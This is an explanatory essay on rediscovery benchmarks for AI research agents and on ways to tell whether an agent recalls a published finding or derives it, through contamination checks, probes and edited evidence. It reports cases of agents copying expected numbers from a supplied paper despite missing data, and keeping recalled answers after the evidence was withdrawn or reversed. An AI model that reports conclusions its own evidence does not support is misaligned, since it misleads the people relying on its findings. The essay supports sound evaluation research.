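# Altered versions of published machine learning findings as a test of recall against reasoning

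## Rediscovery tests and the problem of memory

A research agent is a language model with tools for carrying out an empirical study. It plans experiments, writes and runs code, reads the output and reports conclusions. A rediscovery test is one way to measure how well such an agent does research. The tester gives the agent a question that a published study has already answered, withholds the answer, and compares the agent's conclusion with the published one, called the original answer.

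Language models learn from very large collections of text, including scientific papers, so an agent whose model was trained on a study can state its finding without running any useful experiments. This is recall, meaning that the answer comes from what the model learned in training, whereas in derivation it comes from evidence supplied or produced in the current run. Because both can produce the same answer, some test designers alter the setting of the published study so that its original answer is no longer correct, then check whether the agent's answer changes too. Much of the best evidence from such alterations comes from biology and physics, though the problem applies equally to agents that do machine learning research.

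### What the agent gets and how designers mark it

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a rediscovery test for machine learning built from 30 papers on how language models behave, most from the field's three main conferences in 2024 and 2025. It includes only papers that use public data and models, whose core experiments run within a day on modest hardware, and whose main finding appears in a specific figure or table.

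A language model first breaks each paper into a tree, with the broadest question at the root, narrower questions below it and individual experiments as the leaves. The designers pick the experiment behind a main figure or table and give the agent the question one level above it. If they gave the agent the leaf itself, it would only have to replicate a fully specified experiment.

*Lost in the Middle*, a well-known study of long prompts, is one of the 30. The agent receives the materials and the question of how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits among many others. The designers withhold the experimental design and the conclusion, which is that accuracy is highest when the document comes at the start or the end and lowest when it comes in the middle. For another task, on whether models can correct their own reasoning, the instructions specify two OpenAI models, three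 question sets, a limit of 300 calls per model and a measure of accuracy, and leave the rest to the agent.

When the agent finishes, a separate language model splits its conclusion into single checkable claims, does the same to the paper's text about the chosen result, and judges which of the agent's claims the paper supports. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's claims that match. Coverage, $C$, is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered (the standard name for this is "recall", an awkward word in a discussion of memory). The score is their harmonic mean,

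$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C},$$

usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. An agent cannot score well by making one safe claim, or by making fifty and hoping. Wang and colleagues checked the automatic marking against human annotators and got an $F_1$ of 0.89 on its 0-to-1 scale, but the check they describe covers the splitting into claims. It tells us less about the matching step, where a vague claim might pass for a correct one.

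Every agent averaged below 50. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 46.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's Codex scored 41.9 with GPT-5, and the open-source agent OpenHands scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Wang and colleagues ran most of these experiments in August 2025, so the scores are for agents more than a year old.

The averages also hide how much scores varied by chance from run to run. Each agent tried each task three times, and on a task about whether models can tell they are being tested, Claude Code scored 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would give. Most failures came from planning the wrong experiment or drawing the wrong conclusion; on the project's website, Wang and colleagues attribute 73.6% of errors to planning. In a task on racial bias in medical predictions, for instance, the source study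 removed every racial cue from the patient notes before adding back a single label. According to the designers, the agents skipped that baseline, and two of the four scored zero on every run.

### How memory gets in

Published findings make convenient test items because reviewers have already examined the answer and a program can compare it with the agent's. Checking a new discovery can take a laboratory or a panel of experts. Designers who want to avoid that usually rely on a language model's opinion of the agent's write-up, or on a single leaderboard number. *HeurekaBench* also uses published findings, with research questions grounded in single-cell biology studies and their code.

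But publication also puts the answer into the text used to train models. Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, and it affects rediscovery tests almost by default, since every item began as a public document. In several cases the title alone gives the result, as with the FIRE-Bench papers "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" and "Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are". A model could learn either result from a citation in another paper, even if the original was not in its training data.

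An agent that remembers a paper can even score higher than one that honestly runs the experiment. In one logged run on the *Lost in the Middle* task, an agent sent 4,000 prompts to GPT-3.5 and found accuracy of 53.4% when the relevant document came early, 42.7% in the middle and 45.1% late. The early advantage was statistically clear but the recovery at the end was not, so the agent called it a mild rebound. An agent that remembered the paper could have confidently written "U-shaped", which would have matched the answer key better but claimed more than these data support.

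The self-correction task produced a starker case. The published answer is that models cannot reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. One agent tested GPT-4o on 30 school mathematics problems and reported a strong improvement, because accuracy rose from 63% to 97% over two rounds of review. The improvement may well be an artefact. GPT-4o's first-round score was below the 83% of the weaker GPT-3.5, which looks more like an error in extracting the answers than a failure at arithmetic. Still, the agent reported what its experiment showed, and it would probably have scored higher by copying out the paper's title, since its result did not match the answer key.

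Wang and colleagues argue that the format limits how much an agent gains from having seen the paper, because it must still write working code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This is a reasonable defence against an agent that does nothing, but a weaker one against an agent that runs a poor experiment and then writes down what it remembers, since the marking is based only on the final conclusion. Agents could also have searched the web for the paper. The designers did not block this, but they read the logs and saw no agent do it.

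The low scores put some limit on how much memory can have helped, since agents that perfectly recalled all 30 papers and freely used what they remembered would surely have averaged more than 47. But memory could still explain a high score on a single task. Codex's 91.7, the highest score in the core set, came on *Lost in the Middle*, which has a simple experiment and a famous result. Codex may have scored well because the experiment was easy or because it remembered the result, and the score can't be used to tell which.

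### Comparing papers from before and after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or nothing entered its training data. Researchers can check whether agents rely on memory by comparing their performance on papers from before and after the cutoff. If they do, they should perform better on the earlier papers.

The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so Wang and colleagues first graded every task. They scored each task from one to three on how many steps the study design needs, how carefully it must control for confounding factors, and how complex the analysis is, then used the total to class the task as easy, medium or hard. They compared the groups for OpenHands with each of its two models, using a cutoff of 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.

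| Model | Difficulty | $F_1$ before cutoff (papers) | $F_1$ after cutoff (papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Two of the six comparisons clearly differ in the direction contamination predicts (o4-mini on easy tasks and GPT-5 on medium ones). Both hard comparisons differ in the opposite direction, and the remaining two show almost no difference. Adding ten more papers, on computer vision and the analysis of neural networks, changed the results little. Wang and colleagues conclude that older papers gave no consistent advantage, but they acknowledge that this proves little because the cutoff dates are approximate, nobody outside the companies knows what the training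 data contained, and the groups are tiny. They write that the result suggests "the absence of a strong contamination signal rather than proving its absence".

A paper's official date can also be much later than the date on which a model could have read it, which is another reason for caution. *Lost in the Middle* appeared in a journal in 2024 but circulated as a preprint in 2023. Judging from the scores for individual tasks, o4-mini's "after" group on easy tasks appears to include two papers from a July 2024 conference, which their authors must have finished months earlier. Moving them to the "before" group would change the easy comparison from 58.9 against 42.1 to about 62 against 27. A third paper, from a conference later that year, may belong with them, and moving it too gives about 53 against 32. This doesn't show that o4-mini was reciting, but with seven papers and three noisy runs on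 each, the comparison depends heavily on which group a couple of papers are in.

The method also stops working for models whose training data run past late 2025, because the newest papers in the set come from then and there is no "after" group. Designers can add newer papers, but they have to do so again for every new generation of models.

An average over papers, however well matched, cannot show whether one particular answer came from memory or reasoning. Zhang and Li (2026) make this point for biology tasks in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*. Two agents can behave identically on the original data and differ only when the data are changed, so Zhang and Li use three kinds of edit, which preserve, withdraw or reverse the evidence.

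### Changing the task until the published answer is wrong

An altered variant is a version of a task whose setting the designers have changed so that the original answer no longer holds. Suppose they keep the question and documents of the *Lost in the Middle* task but swap in a model that receives only the last five documents of any prompt. Accuracy will now be high when the relevant document is among the last five, and at every earlier position it will drop to whatever the model can reach without that document. Plotted against position, accuracy will form a step instead of the U-shaped curve that *Lost in the Middle* reported. An agent that runs the experiment and reads its output should be able to find the step. If an agent reports a U, its answer did not come from the data and was probably recalled from the paper.

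Rewording a task leaves the underlying finding unchanged. The designers might ask whether it matters where in a long prompt the useful passage appears, and use new documents on new subjects. The correct answer is still a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the passage is near the start or end. Rewording can catch a model that has memorised the exact text of a test question, which is a concern for examinations with fixed wording, but it can't detect a model that recalls the finding, because the recalled answer is still correct.

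The idea comes from tests of plain language models and was later applied to research agents. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 kinds of task that models handled well and changed the rules while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, they tested addition in base 9 instead of base 10, a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. A model with a general procedure should do about as well under either set of rules. To check that a model understood the new rule, they added an easier question that depends on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right. Yet when prompted to work step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 and only 38.6% in base 9. These figures describe models from early 2023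 and are now dated. Even then, 16 worked examples raised the base-9 score to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues also noted that a changed task may simply be harder than the original, and that a changed rule may not be new to the model (GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11). They concluded that the same model can both reason and recite.

The effect persisted in the next generation of models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reported that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem could reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, by 60%. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested a much smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, on problems whose stated rules contradicted what it had memorised, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Newer models may well do better on both tests.

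In all these tests, the prompt states the new rule and the model only has to follow it. A research agent given an altered variant may not be told about the change. It would then have to find out from its own experiments that the familiar answer no longer holds, and rely on those results over what it recalls.

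## Looking for memory without altering the task

Altered variants take work to build because their designers have to run the experiment to find the new answer and check that the question still makes sense. Testers who suspect recall often start with easier checks that leave the task unchanged. They ask the model whether it knows the study, remove identifying details from the materials and ask it to name the paper, ask for the answer without allowing experiments, or read the agent's working for signs that it recognised the task.

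### An agent that could recite the answer

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried most of these checks on one agent. Interpretability is the part of machine learning concerned with explaining what happens inside a trained network. A circuit is a small group of a network's components that together carry out one task.

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, researchers traced this behaviour to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, and identified the function of each group of heads. "Name mover" heads, for example, copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

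Haklay and colleagues took six tasks from published circuit analyses. Two concern indirect objects, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. The other four are comparing numbers, completing acronyms, picking out coloured objects, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits contain between 8 and 64 components, which the human researchers had sorted into two to seven groups.

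The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It was given the circuit's components and had to work out what each one did. For each component, it could check which next words the output made more likely and which earlier words a head drew on. It could also swap in the component's output from a different prompt and measure how the network's answer changed. After each round, the agent wrote several hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the descriptions by function.

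OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as judge, compared each of the agent's descriptions with all the human descriptions for the same circuit and picked the closest. The main score is the share of components for which GPT-5 picked the group that the human researchers had assigned. GPT-5 scored the descriptions of whole groups in a similar way, and a separate measure compared the groupings without a judge.

The agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of a perfect match. The same was true of a simpler system in which Claude read one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass. If designing its own experiments did not clearly help the agent, the fixed batch may have held enough evidence, or Claude may have been getting part of the answer from another source.

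Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it could recall about the indirect-object circuit, without experiments or web access. It named the 2022 paper and listed the types of head, their exact positions in the network and what each type did. GPT-5 also recalled much of the circuit, but it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic and gave a partly different list of heads. Such recall could lead a model acting as judge to read the published answer into a vague description.

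While working, Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's vocabulary. In one logged run on a name mover head, it offered five hypotheses, tried sentences with other verbs, and settled on "human recipient identification". The simpler system once described the same head as implementing a "name mover" pattern, the paper's own term. Using that term is good evidence of memory, but a tester would have to spot it among hundreds of descriptions. The absence of such terms proves little, because a model doesn't have to write down where a hypothesis came from.

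The agent's reproductions were also imperfect for the circuit that Claude could recite. The low scores that Wang and colleagues measured on FIRE-Bench are therefore less reassuring, because an agent can know a finding and still fail to report it.

Some of the mismatches across the six tasks were probably due to errors in the answer key. In those cases, an agent that recited the published descriptions would have outscored one that reported what its experiments showed. One published analysis describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently find this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking circuit, one head that supposedly fetches the correct object attended to it most strongly in 2% of 500 examples.

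Claude seemed to have no memory of the paper on box tracking itself. Each time the researchers asked, it said it didn't recognise the circuit, but it often went on to describe how such a circuit would have to work. It said the network would link each object to its box, carry that link forward, find the box named in the question and copy its object to the end. This is broadly what the published study found. Claude suggested that retrieval in similar circuits happens in layers 8 to 11, but the published retrieval heads are in layers 14 to 29. That error wouldn't matter in the actual test, because the agent is told where each component is.

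An informed guess of this kind relies on general knowledge of the field rather than on memory of the paper or derivation. It can also easily be right when there are few possible answers. The number-comparison circuit has only two groups, so a judge matching descriptions at random would be right about half the time.

### When a model claims to know a paper

Claude's knowledge of the indirect-object circuit was easy to establish because Claude gave details that nobody could guess. A bare claim to know a paper is much weaker evidence. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gave a model the titles of finance papers and asked for their publication status. The model said it did not know for 96% of them. Its occasional claims that a paper had been published were guesses, and it made them more often about papers that remained unpublished than about published ones.

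Release dates can sometimes show that a model's claim to remember a paper is false, as they did in a dispute on a research forum in 2026. A researcher had taken four recent AI safety papers, hidden everything except the main finding, and asked language models to predict the missing experiments. To screen for memory, he showed each model the same excerpt and asked whether it recognised the paper or could recall what he had removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to know one of the papers, *Alignment Pretraining*, so he marked both models as contaminated. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, made no such claim.

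Another researcher objected that neither Haiku 4.5 nor Sonnet 4.6 could have memorised the paper. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, two months before the paper came out, and Sonnet 4.6 had a stated knowledge cutoff of May 2025. It would also be odd for Haiku to recall something that Fable did not. The first researcher accepted this and suggested that the weaker models had made the memories up.

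He then gave each model a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. No model named any of the six people who wrote *Alignment Pretraining*. For *Conditional Misalignment*, three models named four of the five authors but missed the fifth. This is not strong evidence of memory, because those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject and the fifth had not. Most of the other correct answers were the common surnames "Li" and "Wang". His critic proposed asking for as many details of the paper as possible, and putting the same question to a model that certainly predates it. That seems to me the right control, because the older model's answers would show how much can be guessed.

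Dates can rule out memory of a paper but cannot confirm it, however. *Reconstruction* (2026), a test in which models try to recover the ideas of 643 papers, compared each paper's earliest public date with each model's cutoff. It treats the papers with earlier dates as an upper bound on what the model could have read, since a paper can be public without entering the training data, and a model can be trained on a paper without being able to recall it. Where a company had not published a cutoff, the study assumed one 116 days before the model's release, the shortest gap known for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

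Some testers use dates and probes together. In *Priced Guidance*, a study of whether models can come up with the ideas of future papers, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) screened their papers for memorisation by title, and the 87 in the final test all date from May to September 2026. A probe is more convincing if a tester runs it on many papers and the share the model claims to know drops near its training cutoff. That drop was unclear in *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of whether models can predict which papers get accepted. Given only titles, GPT-5.5, whose training data ended in December 2025, claimed to recall 44% of a sample of preprints from 2024, 17% from 2025 and 23% from 2026. Because it claimed to recall so many papers from after the cutoff, it is hard to know how many of its claims about earlier papers to believe. It was also no more accurate on the papers it claimed to recognise than on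 the rest.

A model's denial that it remembers a paper needs similar caution. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system for proposing research ideas, asked five models about ten recent papers by title and found no evidence of reliable recall. It acknowledges that this kind of test can miss memory of a paper's method or paraphrased content. A title gives the model little to go on, but adding more, such as the abstract, would reveal the content the tester wants it to remember.

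A model can also recognise a paper without knowing its result. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text and data of 180 published studies and told it to compute each result afresh. Among the 169 studies for which it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% but closely matched the original effect size in only 24%. This suggests that the direction of a finding is much easier to get right than the number, although the study did not test memory. A model that vaguely remembers that a treatment helped might pass a rediscovery test that marks only the direction, but it would rarely earn credit in a test that marks exact figures.

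Checking whether models that remember more also score higher might avoid these problems. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), another test of research ideas, makes this comparison across 21 models. Those that could reproduce more of the target papers' background and references scored slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.32. But the oldest model in the set produced the closest matches to the reference lists, apparently by inventing plausible references. A few weak models that make things up could produce a negative correlation even if memory helped the other models.

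### Naming the paper from its data and code

A tester can give a model a study's materials with the names removed and ask which paper they came from. This is closer to what an agent faces during a task than being given the title. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* with 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They gave two coding agents the original data and code, blocked web search, and set 221 tasks such as reporting a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%.

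Neither agent could reliably identify the papers. Claude Code offered a title for nearly all of them but was right for only 18.5%, and it got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11.1%. Codex left the authors, journal and year blank for 92.6% of papers and never got all four details right. Both agents scored about as well on papers published after their cutoffs as on earlier ones. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recall is unlikely to explain the results, and for these tasks I think they are right, because Codex reproduced well over half of the results while showing almost no sign of knowing who wrote the papers.

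The conclusion does not carry over easily to rediscovery tests, though. These agents had working code for the published analysis, so they had little need to remember anything. A rediscovery test withholds the method, so remembering the study would help more. An agent may also know a lot about a study it cannot name. From the same anonymised files, Claude Code inferred 73.5% of the research questions that human annotators had identified, and Codex inferred 70.0%. An agent that can infer a study's research questions may well remember, or guess, its findings.

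Scoring by exact match adds to the problem, since a model that gets most of a title right counts as ignorant. For *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine performance on cognitive science experiments, researchers asked models to name the papers behind 175 experiments and gave partial credit for titles,

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths. They also asked for any formal model that the paper used, which is nearer to what a tester wants to know than the title is.

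Alizadeh and colleagues found more worrying results on 28 social science papers from an existing test, CORE-Bench, which leaves titles and authors visible. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100%, but fell to 88.9% and 76.5% respectively when those details were removed. The researchers take this to mean that the visible details had let the agents retrieve answers without reproducing the analysis. They may be right, but the share of tasks that Codex failed to complete also rose from zero to 16.7%. Codex may have been answering from memory without needing the code to run, or the visible details may have helped it get the code running.

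### Answering without experiments

A more direct baseline is to ask the research question without allowing any experiments. Suppose an agent gets 60% of tasks right when it can run experiments and 45% when it can't. Apart from chance variation between runs, at least 15 points of its score depended on the experiments. The other 45 points could have come from memory, from guessing, or from experiments that only confirmed the answer the agent would have given anyway. Designers have used versions of this baseline for biology questions and scientific formulas.

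In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to machine learning research. They had a language model rewrite the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading conference, as problems with the solutions removed. A model that could not search the literature or run code then proposed a method for each problem, and revised it in response to criticism from itself and a second model. A judge model counted a proposal as a success if it was feasible and complete, and counted a successful proposal as a rediscovery if it matched the published method.

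The best model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70% to 74% of problems in the main comparison, depending on which model criticised its drafts. It rediscovered the published method on only 17% to 19%. Two other open models succeeded on fewer than half of the problems and rediscovered the published method on 6% to 8%. Nobody implemented the proposals, so those counted as successes were not shown to work in practice. The scores also depended on the judge, and switching to a different one moved one of the best model's scores from 74.1% to 84.1%.

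Mishra and colleagues take the gap between success and rediscovery as evidence of real problem-solving rather than recall. I doubt it can show that, because they chose models whose training data ended before the conference's submission deadline. For most of these papers there was little to remember, though they acknowledge that some may have circulated earlier. Even a model that recites whenever it can would be expected to have a low rediscovery rate under these conditions.

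The result is more useful as an estimate of how often a model with broad knowledge of the literature guesses the published answer. One problem called for a form of associative memory suited to hierarchical data. GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller Mistral-24B both proposed moving a standard memory model into hyperbolic space, which has room for branching structures. This was the published solution, so a rediscovery test built on that paper would credit an agent for an idea that two models reached without running anything. For a problem about speeding up AI agents that work through steps in sequence, the published solution adapted a technique from processor design, which neither model proposed.

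### Knowing an answer and using it

Even a clear case of memory leaves open what happened in a particular run. Claude could recite the indirect-object circuit, but the agent had also run experiments on it, and its final descriptions might have come from either. To find out, Haklay and colleagues had to interfere with the evidence. They replaced each tool result with a mixture of the real result and a randomly shuffled copy,

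$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled},$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0, where the results are clean, to 1, where they are pure noise. An agent that was simply reciting should do equally well throughout. Accuracy instead fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so memory alone cannot account for the agent's score.

Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have detected the real pattern despite the noise. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the right name would still put at least 24% there when $\alpha$ is 0.7. If the shuffled part falls in a different place in each prompt, the real pattern could still be visible across several prompts.

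Alizadeh and colleagues saw agents do the opposite. Ten of their tasks lacked the data or code needed to produce a result, and the correct response was to report this. Claude Code and Codex both did so every time when they had only the anonymised files. When the researchers added the published paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. The number came from a supplied document rather than from memory, but the agents still reported a result they could not have derived.

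In both of these cases, a recognition probe or a no-experiment baseline could show that an agent had access to the answer, but not whether it depended on its experiments. The interpretability agent did, while the coding agents sometimes did without them, and the researchers could see this difference only when they damaged or removed the evidence and checked whether the answer changed.

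## Keeping, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Adding noise to an agent's results, as Haklay and colleagues did, can show that the agent needs its evidence, but it doesn't give the agent a different answer to find. Zhang and Li edit the evidence more precisely. They prepare three versions of the data files for each question: one with the evidence intact, one with it missing and one with it pointing to a different answer. They then run the same research agent on all three. Their tasks are biological, mostly about gene activity in single cells, but the same approach could work for machine learning experiments. For instance, a tester could swap the names of two training methods throughout an experiment's logs and check whether the agent now reports the other method as the better one.

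### Why a single run cannot settle it

Suppose an agent receives data $E$, takes steps $\tau$ and gives an answer $a$ that matches the original answer $c^*$. Zhang and Li give a short proof that no grader can establish from this run alone whether the answer depended on the data. For any such run, one can construct two agents that take exactly these steps and give this answer on $E$, but when the data is edited to support another answer, one agent switches and the other repeats $c^*$. A grader that has only the run on $E$ must score both agents equally, because $\tau$, $a$ and $c^*$ are the same for both.

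The proof covers graders that read the agent's working as well as those that mark only its conclusion. The working can still provide good evidence, as when some agents in this study admitted to answering from prior knowledge. But a log can also include a flawless analysis that had no influence on the final answer, and the log may contain no sign of this.

### Three kinds of edit

Zhang and Li classify edits by their effect on the supported answer, $s^*(E)$, which is the answer the data favour. They calculate it with a reference statistic that follows from the question. If the question is which cell type uses a certain gene most, the statistic is the gene's average activity in each type, and the supported answer is the type with the highest average. On a sound question, the supported answer is also the original answer, so $s^*(E) = c^*$.

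A null edit, $T_0$, changes the files but leaves the supported answer the same. A withdrawal, $T_W$, removes the evidence needed to settle the question. A flip, $T_F$, makes the data support a different option, $c'$. In symbols,

$$s^*(T_0E) = s^*(E), \qquad s^*(T_WE)\ \text{is undefined}, \qquad s^*(T_FE) = c' \neq c^*.$$

An answer is evidence-grounded if it stays the same after the null edit, changes to $c'$ after the flip, and after the withdrawal either changes or is accompanied by a statement that the data are inconclusive. The null edit is a control. A language model's answers vary from run to run, and an agent might change its answer after any edit to its files, so a changed answer after a flip is weak evidence of grounding unless answers stay the same after an irrelevant edit.

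In the single-cell files, null edits shuffle the order of cells and genes and rename the cells and donors. Withdrawals delete the gene in question, remove one of the groups being compared, or even out the number of cells of each type. Flips exchange the values of two genes, move a gene's activity from one cell type to another, or discard cells of the most common type until another type outnumbers it. After each edit, Zhang and Li recalculate the reference statistic on every file, including the raw counts, and keep the version only if the statistic behaves as intended. They also pre-registered the statistics, so they couldn't later choose a calculation that made the agents look better or worse.

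An edit can leave traces in the files. During development, one agent discovered a swap because the header of a compressed file contained an old file name. Single-cell files also include precomputed summaries, which would still show the unedited values. Zhang and Li therefore run every version, including the original, through the same program, which removes the summaries and rewrites the headers. A machine learning version of the test would similarly need to remove or rewrite saved plots, cached scores and run names.

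### One question in all its versions

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the original answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value in the original file.

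Shuffling and renaming leave PECAM1 as the supported answer. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from every part of the file. The flip swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in each cell, so PAX7 has the endothelial pattern and becomes the supported answer.

Zhang and Li ran this question 16 times, three times with each of five models and once with another agent. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original data, after the null edit and after the deletion. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing after the deletion but chose it anyway as "the only option left". Only the three runs of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, stated that the remaining data were not enough to decide. After the flip, those three runs and two of the three by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra switched to PAX7, while the other 11 kept PECAM1.

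### From three answers to one score

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of cases in which the agent is correct on the original data, reacts to the withdrawal and follows the flip:

$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^* \ \wedge\ \big(a(T_WE) \neq a(E)\ \vee\ \text{flag}(T_WE)\big)\ \wedge\ a(T_FE) = c'\,\big].$$

Here $a(\cdot)$ is the agent's answer on a given version, "flag" is an explicit statement that the data do not support an answer, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". A strict variant requires the flag and gives no credit for changing the answer alone. The score doesn't penalise an agent for knowing biology, as long as its answer changes when the data change. Zhang and Li measure stability under null edits separately.

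The same runs divide the correct answers into groups according to how the agent behaved on the edited files.

| Route | After withdrawal | After flip | Runs on the PECAM1 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes answer or flags the gap | Follows | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps original answer, no flag | Follows | 2 |
| Reacts to withdrawal only | Changes answer or flags the gap | Keeps original answer | 0 |
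| Recalled | Keeps original answer, no flag | Keeps original answer | 11 |
| Other | Either | Picks a third option or gives no answer | 0 |

Accuracy counts all five groups, and EGA counts only the derived group. On this question, accuracy is 16 out of 16 and EGA is 3 out of 16.

The labels describe behaviour, and Zhang and Li say they did not observe recall or elimination directly. "Eliminated" also covers some valid reasoning. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent can still check the other three genes, find that none has the endothelial pattern and infer that the fourth must be correct. That inference uses the supplied data and the assumption that one of the options is right. EGA is therefore somewhat too harsh for a tester concerned mainly with memory, and the share of runs that follow the flip is a clearer measure.

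### Where the questions came from

In *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, Luo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built the single-cell benchmark that Zhang and Li edited. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, listed the conclusions of 41 published studies and turned some into multiple-choice questions. A human expert reviewed and revised the questions, leaving 193. An answer earns full credit if it matches the original answer exactly, and half credit if it includes some of the correct options and no wrong ones.

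A single statistic can settle only 22 of the 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of those 22, nearly one in five, because the supplied data did not support the original answer. In one case a relevant gene was missing from the files, and in another the data favoured a different marker gene. The remaining 18 come from 13 studies and cover which cell types are common, how their proportions change in disease, which cells use a given gene, which genes mark a cell type, and which genes change between conditions.

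Luo and colleagues had already checked whether agents were answering from memory. Agents given no data scored lower but still well above chance. The researchers then paired each question with an unrelated dataset and told the agents to answer from the data provided. Scores fell substantially and the agents often reported that they had too little information, which Luo and colleagues took as support for the benchmark's validity. That conclusion may be too strong, because a dataset from the wrong study is easy to spot, and an agent that declines to use it could still fall back on memory when the right dataset is missing only one gene.

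For contrast, Zhang and Li added four genetics problems from *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026). *GeneBench-Pro* contains 129 problems with simulated data, built at OpenAI. Li and Ho avoided well-known papers and textbook examples so that agents would have little to remember. An answer passes only if every number in it falls within a set tolerance. In the four problems, an edit changes the correct answer by an exact rule. For example, swapping the patients and the healthy controls reverses the sign of the difference between them.

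The agents used three scaffolds, which are software that lets a model run code and handle files. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, with three runs per task and version. Biomni, an agent designed for biology, ran once on Sonnet 5. No agent had web access, and the prompt was identical for every version of a task. The agents had to state their confidence in their answer and whether the data supported it. Zhang and Li checked the logs of all 2,944 runs for attempts to reach the answer key or files outside the task, and found none.

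### High accuracy, much lower grounding

The table gives the results on the 18 single-cell questions, in per cent.

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Flags the withdrawal | Follows the flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
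| Codex, GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni, Sonnet 5 | 100 | not run | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, so opening the files added only 12 points. They answered most questions correctly from the question alone. When Zhang and Li also removed the short description of the study, accuracy without the data fell only to 78%. EGA was 41%.

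After null edits, answers agreed with those on the original data 98% of the time, the same rate as two runs on identical files. After a withdrawal, the Claude agents still scored 77% when graded against the original answer. They often noticed that something was missing, and their median time rose from 30 to 49 seconds. Only 35% of runs stated that the question could not be answered from the data, and 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. After a flip, 61% of runs followed the new evidence, 30% kept the original answer, and the rest chose something else or gave no answer.

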